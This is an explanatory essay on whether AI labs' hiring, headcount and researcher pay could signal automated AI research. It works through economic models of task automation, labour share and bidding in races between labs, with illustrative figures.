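# AI researcher hiring and pay as a signal of automated AI research

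## How hiring and pay could reveal automated AI research

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI employ researchers and engineers to design, train and test the most capable AI models. Several of these labs openly aim to automate AI research, which means having AI systems do some or all of that work. If they succeed, they should be among the first employers to change whom they hire and what they pay. Outsiders can see little of a lab's internal progress, but they can learn something about its job offers, headcount and wage bill from the press and company filings. Hiring and pay could therefore be an early sign of how far automation has gone.

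So far, the signals from hiring and pay look odd given the progress OpenAI reports in automating research. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had by September of that year reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet labs have paid record sums for human researchers, with Meta's offers in 2025 reportedly reaching $300 million over four years (WIRED, cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). Labs also keep hiring. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

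An employer who expects a machine to do a job within two years has little obvious reason to bid up pay for the people who do it now. Perhaps the labs bidding for researchers doubt their own timetable. Researchers may also become more valuable in the years just before automation, or their pay may reflect something else, such as rivalry between rich companies. Kopytoff (2025), in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*, observed that the companies bidding for researchers readily conceded that building an AI far smarter than people still depended on people. He also noted that some companies had slowed their hiring of ordinary software engineers, so demand for technical staff was already starting to differ by type of work.

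### What AI researchers do, and what it means to automate it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research includes deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Job titles loosely match this division. Research engineers spend more of their time on engineering and research scientists spend more on research, though most do some of both.

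*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would need less computing power with sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the other words in a text. In the first stage, the researcher comes up with this idea and ranks it above others. In the second, they design the experiment, which includes writing and debugging the code and assembling the data. In the third, they run the experiment, perhaps across many machines, while someone watches for signs of failure. In the fourth, they analyse the results and decide whether the modified model is still good enough, which informs the next idea.

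These stages take very different amounts of time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers to describe their work. They considered hypotheses and planning vital, but their descriptions suggested that these took relatively little of a project's time and that coding and debugging took a great deal, even for senior people. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. The interviews predate the spread of coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision), so they describe the job before substantial automation began.

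"Automating research" can therefore mean many things, which a detailed list of tasks helps to distinguish. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes its method from O\*NET, a database that economists use to divide American jobs into tasks. It lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier lab under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each task is rated from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request under a person's supervision. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Under partial automation, some tasks are near the top of this scale while others remain near the bottom; full automation would put every task that progress depends on at 5.

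Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, so the difference between partial and full automation matters a great deal for hiring. Suppose coding and debugging take up 80 per cent of a project's time and an AI system makes them instant. The remaining 20 per cent still takes as long as before, so the project finishes only five times faster. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes instant, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*). Anthropic reports that it has already met this limit, when the large volume of new code made human code review a bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort.

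People who can do those remaining tasks become more valuable to a lab. Once AI systems can do those tasks too, a lab can add a researcher by paying for the computing power to run another copy of the system. Some staff would probably stay even then. Anthropic expects that people in a fully automated lab would move most of their effort to oversight and verification.

### Takeoff, complements and substitutes

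A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research that improves AI. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring about an "intelligence explosion", according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Takeoff could begin before AI research is fully automated because, as Epoch AI points out, AI systems would probably give researchers a large boost well before they could replace them. Progress may therefore accelerate while labs still employ many researchers.

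How researchers' pay changes in those years depends on whether AI is a complement that makes their work more valuable or a substitute that replaces them. In a restaurant kitchen, a better oven is a complement to the cook, who can produce more meals in an evening and is worth more to the owner. A dishwashing machine is a substitute for the porter who washes up by hand.

Most pairs of inputs fall between these two cases. Economists measure where a pair falls using the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio in which a firm uses the two inputs, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. Suppose an hour of machine washing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to an hour of the porter's time. The elasticity is about 0.5 if the restaurant responds by using 5 per cent more machine time for each hour of the porter's, and about 2 if it uses 20 per cent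 more.

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, economists call the inputs gross complements. When machine time gets cheaper, the restaurant buys more of it relative to the porter's time, but too little to make up for the lower price, so the machine's share of the washing-up budget falls and the porter's share rises. Above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes and the porter's share falls.

In a lab, the two inputs are researchers and research compute, meaning the computing power used for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. AI systems run on compute, so a better AI system changes what a unit of compute can do. It can also change the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. An agent that writes excellent code but can't tell which experiments are promising complements researchers, because it needs a person to direct it. If it could also choose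 experiments well, it would become a substitute for them.

### How labs pay researchers

At a frontier lab, base salary is paid in cash and is often the smaller part of a senior employee's pay. Much of the rest comes as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, so its holder gains only if the share becomes worth more than that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share for free once certain conditions are met.

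Staff earn these awards gradually, through vesting. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most of Anthropic's restricted stock units have a service condition that takes four years to satisfy and a second condition that depends on the company's stock-market listing. Staff who leave early ordinarily forfeit whatever has not vested. An offer of millions over four years therefore does not commit the lab to four years of payments, and a lab could make one while expecting to need the person for only two years.

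Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs arrange tender offers, in which the company or an outside investor buys shares from staff at a set price. In May 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A tender offer in April 2026 paid $25.91 a share. International Business Times UK gives the average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options as $2.89, so someone who exercised an option at that price and sold the share in the offer would have gained about $23 before tax. Nearly all of that gain came from the rise in the company's value after the grant, so it is little guide to what Anthropic would have paid to hire the same person in 2026.

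Company accounts give another figure, because accounting rules can make the expense recorded for stock-based pay differ widely from what staff receive. NDTV Profit notes that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had recognised no expense for its restricted stock units, because under those rules its listing did not yet count as probable. A researcher's pay can therefore mean the value of an offer on the day the lab makes it, the expense in the company's accounts, or the money the researcher eventually receives. The offer is the most useful of these as a signal of automation, because it reflects what the lab expected from the hire at the time.

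### Price, number and labour share

Automated AI research could show up in how much labs pay researchers, how many they hire, and the labour share, which is the fraction of research spending that goes to staff rather than compute.

There is no single price for AI researchers' work. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of about $1 million a year for ordinary researchers at a frontier lab and more than $30 million for the stars, and pay for the two groups could easily move in different directions.

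Researcher headcount also has to be interpreted carefully, because it can keep rising while the mix of new hires changes. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* describes a falling share of junior hires at Anthropic while the number of technical hires was still growing.

The labour share is the fraction of spending on researchers and research compute that goes to researchers' pay. It equals *wL* / (*wL* + *C*), where *w* is average pay, *L* is the number of researchers and *C* is spending on research compute. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of research spending, which is one minus the labour share, together with researcher headcount.

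Headcount, pay and the labour share can easily move in different directions. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and spends $4 billion on research compute, which gives a labour share of 20 per cent. If over the next two years it doubles pay, hires 500 more people and raises its compute budget to $27 billion, the labour share halves to 10 per cent during a hiring boom. If it instead hires nobody, triples pay and raises compute only to $6 billion, the labour share rises to 33 per cent during a hiring freeze. In either case, tracking only one of these measures could lead to the wrong conclusion.

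### Three candidate patterns

If automation were well under way, **pay might rise** for as long as people still did some essential part of the work, because AI systems would make each researcher more productive and labs would compete for the people who direct those systems best. Epoch AI expects something like this for star researchers, whose deep intuition and long experience of running projects should earn them more and more as research turns into managing many AI agents.

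The second pattern is **frozen hiring**. A lab that can run another copy of an AI researcher does not need to recruit a human one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the labs' "incredible salaries" and then asks what would happen if companies no longer had to compete for human researchers. A freeze counts as a sign of automation only if research keeps growing while it lasts, since a lab that has run out of money also stops hiring. The effect on pay is harder to predict. Job offers are the best measure of the market price for researchers, but a lab with no vacancies makes none, just when they would be most informative. The lab might also still pay a lot to keep the few people it cannot do without.

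The first pattern could also give way to the second. Pay would rise while AI handled most tasks and people did the rest, and hiring would stop once AI took over the remaining tasks. Record pay would then be a symptom of approaching automation, but when an offer was made, it would look the same as pay that was going to rise for decades.

Automation might not affect all staff at once. Anthropic describes a career path on which junior staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced staff work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior staff decide which problems to work on. If AI systems take over the junior work first, a lab could stop hiring juniors while still competing hard for senior people. Evidence about the order of events within each grade is therefore more useful than a company-wide total.

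### When an observation counts as a signal

The strength of an observation as evidence for a hypothesis depends on how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. For evidence *E* and hypothesis *H*, it is P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*). Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so an observation that fits the hypothesis well barely changes the odds if it is almost as probable when the hypothesis is false.

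In an example with invented figures, someone might start by giving a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that AI systems will do nearly all of a lab's research within two years. Record pay might have an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false, since a funding boom or a bitter rivalry could also produce it. Seeing record pay would then multiply the odds by 80/60, or about 1.33, which raises the probability only from 20 to 25 per cent.

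A hiring freeze at a lab whose research is expanding would be a rarer event. If it has a 30 per cent chance of happening when the hypothesis is true and a 3 per cent chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 10, and seeing a freeze should move the same person from 20 to about 71 per cent. Seeing no freeze is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Its ratio is 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, which lowers the probability from 20 to roughly 15 per cent.

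The hardest part is estimating the denominator, which is how likely the same figures would be without any automation. One also can't simply multiply the ratios for several observations together. High pay and fast hiring may both result from the same surge in investment, so treating them as independent would count the same evidence twice. The hypothesis also has to be specific. A fall in junior hiring might be strong evidence that AI already writes most of a lab's code, but almost no evidence about whether AI will soon choose the lab's experiments.

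## What economic theory predicts for pay as research is automated

As AI takes over research, researchers' pay should change with the value that one more researcher adds to a lab. In a competitive labour market, a lab keeps hiring until the next researcher would add no more value than they cost, so the wage settles at that added value, which economists call the marginal product of labour. A simple model in which AI automates research task by task shows why this value might first rise a long way and then fall.

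### A model of research tasks

Suppose that research consists of many small tasks and that every project needs all of them. AI systems do a fraction *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. The lab has *L* researchers and *A* units of AI labour, where one unit does as much work on an automated task as one researcher would. If the lab spreads both evenly, each automated task gets *A*/*f* of AI labour and each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *f*) of human labour. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, the lab's research output *Y* is

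*Y* = (*A*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

In this formula, 1 per cent more researchers means about (1 − *f*) per cent more output, so one extra researcher adds (1 − *f*)*Y*/*L*. If each unit of research is worth one unit of money to the lab, that is also the wage:

*w* = (1 − *f*)*Y*/*L*

Researchers' total pay is then (1 − *f*)*Y*, which makes the labour share 1 − *f*. It falls steadily as AI takes over more tasks. (The share here covers only human and AI labour and leaves out compute for experiments.)

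In a hypothetical lab with one researcher and 100 units of AI labour, the researcher produces 1 unit of research and earns 1 when no tasks are automated. When AI does half the tasks, output is 20 and the wage is 10. The wage peaks at about 14, when AI does a little under three-quarters of the tasks. At 90 per cent automation, output is about 87 but the wage has fallen to about 8.7. At 99 per cent, output is 101 and the wage is back to about 1.

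The wage rises and then falls because automation raises output per researcher but shrinks the part of the work that people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, and later economists call these the productivity effect and the displacement effect. As AI goes from doing none of the tasks to doing half of them, output grows twentyfold and people's part of the work halves, so the wage grows tenfold. Between 50 and 90 per cent, output grows a little over fourfold but people's part shrinks to a fifth, so the wage falls slightly. Between 90 and 99 per cent, output grows by only 16 per cent while people's part shrinks to a tenth, so the wage falls much further.

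The level of pay is therefore a poor guide to how far automation has gone. In this example, the wage is 10 both when AI does half the tasks and when it does about 88 per cent of them, but the labour share falls from 50 per cent to 12 per cent.

The wage also has a floor, because a researcher never earns less than an equivalent unit of AI labour. In the example, the wage reaches this floor at just over 99 per cent automation, when each remaining task gets as much human labour as each automated task gets AI labour. If AI became able to do still more tasks, the lab would do best to move some of its people back to automated tasks, where each is worth as much as one unit of AI labour. The floor rises from 0.1 when AI does half the tasks to 1 when it can do all of them. At a real lab, it would be roughly the cost of the computing power needed to run an AI system as good as the researcher, which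 could be high for as long as chips are scarce.

### What moves the peak

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can), Korinek and Suh (2024) analyse a more general version of this model for a whole economy, with capital in place of AI labour. They find the same rise and fall in wages for a given amount of capital per worker, but they mostly assume an elasticity of substitution below 1, which makes the tasks gross complements.

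With an elasticity of 0.5, output in the lab example becomes *Y* = 1/(*f*²/*A* + (1 − *f*)²/*L*) and the wage becomes ((1 − *f*)*Y*/*L*)². The results differ a good deal from the Cobb-Douglas case:

| Tasks done by AI | Wage (elasticity 1) | Labour share (elasticity 1) | Wage (elasticity 0.5) | Labour share (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 10 | 50% | 3.9 | 99% |
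| 75% | 13.9 | 25% | 13.5 | 92% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 10% | 30.5 | 55% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |

When tasks are stronger complements, pay rises more slowly at first, because plentiful AI labour on half the tasks helps little while the half that people do still limits output. Pay peaks later, at about 90 per cent automation, and the peak is more than twice as high. Pay then falls much more steeply. The labour share barely moves until AI does most of the tasks, so it would give little early warning. Korinek and Suh give a more extreme example, with an elasticity of 0.2 and ten units of capital per worker. Wages in it rise until machines do about 83 per cent of tasks, and have fallen by about 85 per cent by the time machines do 91 per cent. It is unclear which elasticity is right for a frontier lab, because estimates of how easily compute replaces researchers are still rough.

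The amount of AI labour matters as much as the elasticity. In the Cobb-Douglas case, when AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing 90 per cent of them, the wage falls from 10 to 8.7 if the lab has 100 units of AI labour throughout. If the lab builds up to 1,000 units, the wage rises to about 69. With only one unit of AI labour per researcher, the wage never gets more than about a third above its starting level, and it starts to fall once AI does 22 per cent of the tasks. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that "so-so" automation threatens workers more than "brilliant" automation does. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, describe "so-so" automation as displacing workers from many tasks while barely improving productivity.

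Pay therefore depends on how fast AI learns new tasks relative to how fast labs add computing power to run it. Korinek and Suh simulate this relationship for the whole economy. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If that takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation outpaces investment and wages collapse, but machines still cannot do some tasks. Wages start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again. These dates come from assumed parameters, so they are illustrations, not forecasts.

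In the extreme case where a lab could buy as much AI labour as it wanted at a fixed price, researchers' pay would keep rising until AI could do the last task, then drop all at once. Labs can't buy chips and power fast enough for this, so pay would probably follow a path between this one and the gentler curve with fixed AI labour.

A falling labour share does not mean that pay is about to fall. Autor and Kausik start, like the worked example, from the identity that the wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages peak depends only on capital per worker. In the Cobb-Douglas example, with 100 units of AI labour per researcher, wages peak at a labour share of about 27 per cent. As long as the actual share is above the level at which wages peak, more automation lowers the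 share and raises pay. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all in this position, and that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their result wouldn't hold if the share fell because employers had gained market power.

### Whether people run out of tasks

The model also assumes that the list of tasks never changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks in which people have an advantage raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Checking the work of AI agents could be such a task at a lab. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine basic tasks that people already did. Prompt engineering, for instance, involves deciding what output one wants, writing an instruction, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI system that could do each of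 these could do the new job from the start. For AI research, the disagreement is about whether overseeing AI systems takes abilities that those systems lack.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that labour income can persist even if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero. This happens if technology makes people productive enough in the tasks they still do, and the rest of the economy improves fast enough, to offset the loss of tasks. In principle, a few researchers who each direct a vast number of AI agents could earn a great deal until the last research tasks are automated.

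### Bottlenecks and expertise

Pay also depends on how the tasks in a job fit together. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the result. As Alex Imas and a co-author explain in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the worker in this model divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others.

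Suppose a researcher's job has four tasks, each done at quality 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI does two of the tasks at the same quality, the researcher has twice as long for each of the other two and does them at quality 2, so output rises to 4. If the AI does its two tasks somewhat worse than the researcher did, at quality 0.8, output still rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that measures that only add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

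The same model suggests that pay and employment could fall abruptly. Imas imagines that automating one task costs a firm $10 million. The firm saves no salary if nineteen other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole salary if the task is the last one, so its incentive to automate is strongest at the end. A reader who commented on the essay summarized the warning to white-collar workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". A lab's pay and headcount might therefore not fall until AI could do almost the whole job.

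The effect on pay also depends on whether AI takes over the easy or the hard parts of a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines can't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter it. If machines take over the easy tasks, the job becomes more specialised and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

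They tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by the rarity of the words in job descriptions. Computers took over much of the basic bookkeeping of accounting clerks and left them with problem-solving. The clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept work such as counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million. Across all the occupations, pay and employment tended to move in the directions the theory predicts. However, these changes took almost forty years, which gave people time to train for jobs or leave them, and AI research could change much faster.

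The same coding agent could raise pay for some jobs in an AI lab and lower it for others. For a research scientist, writing code is probably the easier part of the job and choosing experiments the harder part, so automated coding should make the job more specialised and better paid. It could lower pay for a research engineer whose main expertise is writing difficult code, because the need for that skill would no longer keep other people out of the job.

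### When cheaper research means more researchers

The worked example assumes that each extra unit of research is worth the same to the lab however much it already has. But a lab may run short of good ideas, or of compute to test them. If four times as much research is worth only twice as much, pay in the Cobb-Douglas case peaks at little more than double its starting level, when AI does about 55 per cent of the tasks. By 90 per cent, pay is slightly below where it began, and by 99 per cent it is only a tenth of its starting level. Korinek and Suh likewise find that wages start to fall earlier if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Compute for experiments could be in fixed supply at a lab, at least until the lab can buy more.

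The example also fixes the number of researchers, so any change in demand for them appears in their pay. A lab that can find plenty of qualified people at the going rate would change its headcount instead. Whether headcount rises or falls depends on how much more research the lab wants as research gets cheaper. Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day and then become able to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine of the workers. If the lower price makes sales grow more than tenfold, it hires more. Headcount stays the same when the price elasticity of demand is 1, meaning sales grow just enough to offset the lower price.

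A lab is the main user of its own research, so demand for that research depends mainly on how much the lab itself wants. If its 1,000 researchers become ten times as productive, it needs only 100 to do as much research as before, but 2,000 to do twenty times as much. How much it values more research depends on what a better model would earn and how closely rivals are following, so a lab could well be hiring rapidly when AI already does much of the work.

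Autor and Thompson assume that the elasticity of demand is above 1. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could instead have fallen because each clerk got more done and employers needed only so much accounting. Similarly, a lab that had as much research as it could use would cut its staff if each researcher got more done.

### Researchers who cannot switch tasks

In the basic model, all researchers are identical and can move at once to whatever work remains. The formulas give the same wages for 1,000 researchers with 100,000 units of AI labour as for one researcher with 100. When AI does half the tasks, all 1,000 earn 10 in the Cobb-Douglas case. If 500 of them can do only the tasks that AI has taken over, the other 500 have to cover all the remaining work, and their scarcity raises their pay to about 14 each. Those who can't switch compete directly with AI and earn about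 0.07. Average pay is about 7, although no researcher earns close to that amount.

The pay gap should narrow as people retrain. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, includes how quickly people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The faster they move, the less the remaining tasks limit output. But some people may never be able to move. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while everyone else's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Very high pay for a few researchers could therefore be a sign of advancing automation even while pay falls for most technical staff.

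### Why hiring can stop before pay falls

In these models, a lab can change its staff at no cost, and Korinek and Suh suggest adjustment costs as a subject for further work. In practice, a lab has to find, persuade and train each recruit, and letting people go can mean severance payments, lost knowledge and lower morale. A lab deciding whether to hire therefore has to consider how long the new researcher will stay valuable, as well as what they would add today.

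Suppose a researcher adds $3 million a year to a lab's output and earns $2 million, recruiting one costs $1 million, and dismissing one later costs another $1 million. The lab gains $1 million for each year of work, so it takes two years to recover the costs of recruitment and dismissal. If the lab expects AI to take over the job in four years, it expects to gain $2 million by hiring. If it expects this to happen in 18 months, hiring would lose it $500,000, so it stops hiring. If dismissal cost nothing, hiring someone for those 18 months would instead gain the lab $500,000.

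Existing researchers remain just as valuable to the lab during this freeze. The lab has already paid to recruit them, and each still brings in $1 million a year more than they earn. If a rival tried to hire one of them, the lab could offer a raise of up to $1 million a year, or more to put off the cost of losing them. Hiring can therefore stop while pay is at or near its peak. Later, AI might reduce what a researcher adds to $1.5 million a year. The lab would then lose $500,000 a year on each one at their old pay, but keeping someone who was likely to leave within two years would still be cheaper than dismissing them.

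The order could be different if pay for new recruits fell easily. At $1.4 million a year, a recruit who was useful for only 18 months would bring in $2.4 million more than they earned, which would cover the $2 million cost of hiring and dismissing them, so the lab would keep hiring at lower pay. But recruits might refuse such an offer, especially if they wanted extra pay for taking a job they expected to disappear. Labs that pay largely in unvested stock also have less to lose from a short-lived hire, because a lab can keep hiring for longer as automation approaches if it costs less to part with staff.

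## What theory says about bidding for researchers in a close race

In models of task automation, a researcher's value is what they add to a lab's output. In a race between labs, a researcher can also change which lab wins, and that may be worth a great deal even if total output barely changes. The extra pay a lab offers for this reason is a race premium.

### One more researcher in a two-lab contest

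Economists study races with contest models, in which each competitor's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its rivals'. Suppose two labs with *x*₁ and *x*₂ researchers compete for a prize worth *V*. In the simplest contest, lab 1 wins with probability

*p* = *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

One extra researcher at lab 1 raises this probability by about *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)². If both labs have *x* researchers, the increase is 1/(4*x*), so the hire is worth *V*/(4*x*). If lab 1 instead poaches the researcher from lab 2, its rival also loses one, so the probability rises by 1/(2*x*) and the hire is worth *V*/(2*x*), twice as much.

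With a prize of $1 trillion and 1,000 researchers at each lab, an extra researcher raises the chance of winning by only 0.025 percentage points, but that is worth $250 million. A poached researcher is worth $500 million. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the prize's real value, and if it were $100 billion, the same hires would be worth $25 million and $50 million. The figures cover the researcher's whole stay until the race ends, so $250 million would mean $50 million a year in a five-year race.

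Half the value of a poached researcher comes from weakening the rival, so lab 1 would gain about $250 million even if the researcher left lab 2 for a job outside the race. At least one company seems to reason this way. In Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the bidding for AI staff in China, an employee of a large technology company describes approaching the ten most important people at a rival. If they don't want to switch employers, the company encourages them to found a start-up and offers to help them find investors.

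A researcher who is between jobs can also command the higher figure, as long as they are sure to join one of the two labs. Each lab then compares employing the researcher with having them work for its rival, and the difference is again about $500 million. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes a model he developed with Newbery that treats a patent race as an auction. The most a firm will bid is the difference between its profit if it wins and its profit if it loses. 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里。*, a Chinese commentary, applies the same idea to researchers' pay, arguing that buyers bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher.

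These values are the most a lab would pay, and most researchers earn far less. If both labs paid all their researchers $500 million, they would spend the entire $1 trillion prize. Researchers also need to be scarce to capture much of the premium. If the labs could hire any number of equally good people for $1 million each for the whole race, each lab would keep hiring until one more researcher was worth only $1 million, which in this example would take 250,000 researchers per lab. In practice, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out, people need years to learn how to build frontier models, so higher pay attracts few more researchers in the short term. Bidding therefore mostly raises pay for people who already have the skills.

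### How the premium changes with the gap between labs

Under the formula above, a lab with only 500 of the 2,000 researchers still wins a quarter of the time, and a poached researcher is still worth $500 million to either lab. If a clear lead nearly settles the contest instead, the premium depends much more on how close the race is.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a contest of this kind, in which the odds depend on how many months apart the labs reach a very advanced level of AI. For two labs, with lab 1 ahead by *d* months, lab 1 wins with probability

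*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*κd*))

Here *κ* measures how much arriving early matters. When *κ* is zero, the contest is a lottery that ignores arrival dates, and when it is very high, the first lab to arrive almost always wins. An extra month of lead is worth about *κp*(1 − *p*)*V*, which is highest when *p* is one half. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075 so that the labs in the model choose to use half of their compute for research. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. The table uses this *κ*, and one four times as high, for two labs competing for a $1 trillion prize.

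| Lab 1's lead | Value of another month (*κ* = 0.075) | Value of another month (*κ* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18.8 billion | $75 billion |
| 12 months | $15.4 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 24 months | $9.1 billion | $220 million |
| 36 months | $4.4 billion | $6 million |

In the more decisive contest, time is worth more when the labs are level, but it loses nearly all of its value once one lab is two years ahead. This applies equally to the leader and the follower, because either lab's gain is the other's loss.

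The two contests give similar values for a single researcher. If adding one researcher to 1,000 shortened an 18-month race by 0.1 per cent, the lab would save about 13 hours. At the lower value of *κ*, that would be worth roughly $340 million to a lab level with its rival. The true saving would probably be smaller, because labs can't divide all research neatly among more people.

Economists first developed many of these ideas for patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race in which the date of discovery is random but a firm that spends more tends to succeed sooner. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, as in the simple contest. When more firms enter, each spends less, but the first discovery comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model in a paper also called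 *Market Structure And Innovation*, and found instead that each firm spends more as rivalry grows. Loury's firms pay the whole cost at the start, whereas Lee and Wilde's keep paying until someone wins, so a faster rival also reduces how long they have to pay. Salaries are more like Lee and Wilde's ongoing costs and signing bonuses more like Loury's upfront ones, so it is unclear whether another serious competitor would make each lab spend more or less on researchers.

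Neither of these models lets a firm build up a lead. Harris and Vickers (1987) do in *Racing with Uncertainty*, and they find that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Gilbert also describes earlier models in which a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, because the leader could answer any challenge, and the leader then no longer has to worry about its rivals. On this account, labs should bid hardest for researchers when they are level, and the premium should fade at every lab once one has a decisive lead.

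A lead in AI might become decisive quickly during a takeoff. Labs would then have the strongest reason to bid for researchers just before the lead became decisive, while a small head start could still determine the winner. Afterwards, the pay premium could disappear even if the winner still needed human researchers. A sudden fall in pay might therefore mean that one lab had won rather than that AI had replaced researchers.

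The link between closeness and effort is less certain than the table might suggest. Gilbert discusses simulations by Doraszelski in which a leader coasts on the knowledge it has built up while the follower spends more to catch up. Very high offers from a lab that was behind would fit those simulations better than Harris and Vickers' model. A laboratory experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, found only limited support for their model. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicts.

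### Know-how from a rival

Researchers who switch labs also bring knowledge of what their old lab tried. Chinese researchers call this a "recipe", according to Wallstreetcn. It includes the model's size, the mix of training data, the training approach and many small tricks, and much of it comes from failed experiments. One full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more in compute, which a lab can save by hiring someone who already knows the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has claimed that many algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million and fit in a few lines of code, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the American government for help against espionage at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the secrets' value.

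Know-how saves a lab both money and time. The money saved is worth the same no matter how close the race is, but the time saved is worth most when the labs are close. When the labs in the table are level, saving one day is worth about $600 million at the lower value of *κ*, far more than most experiments would cost.

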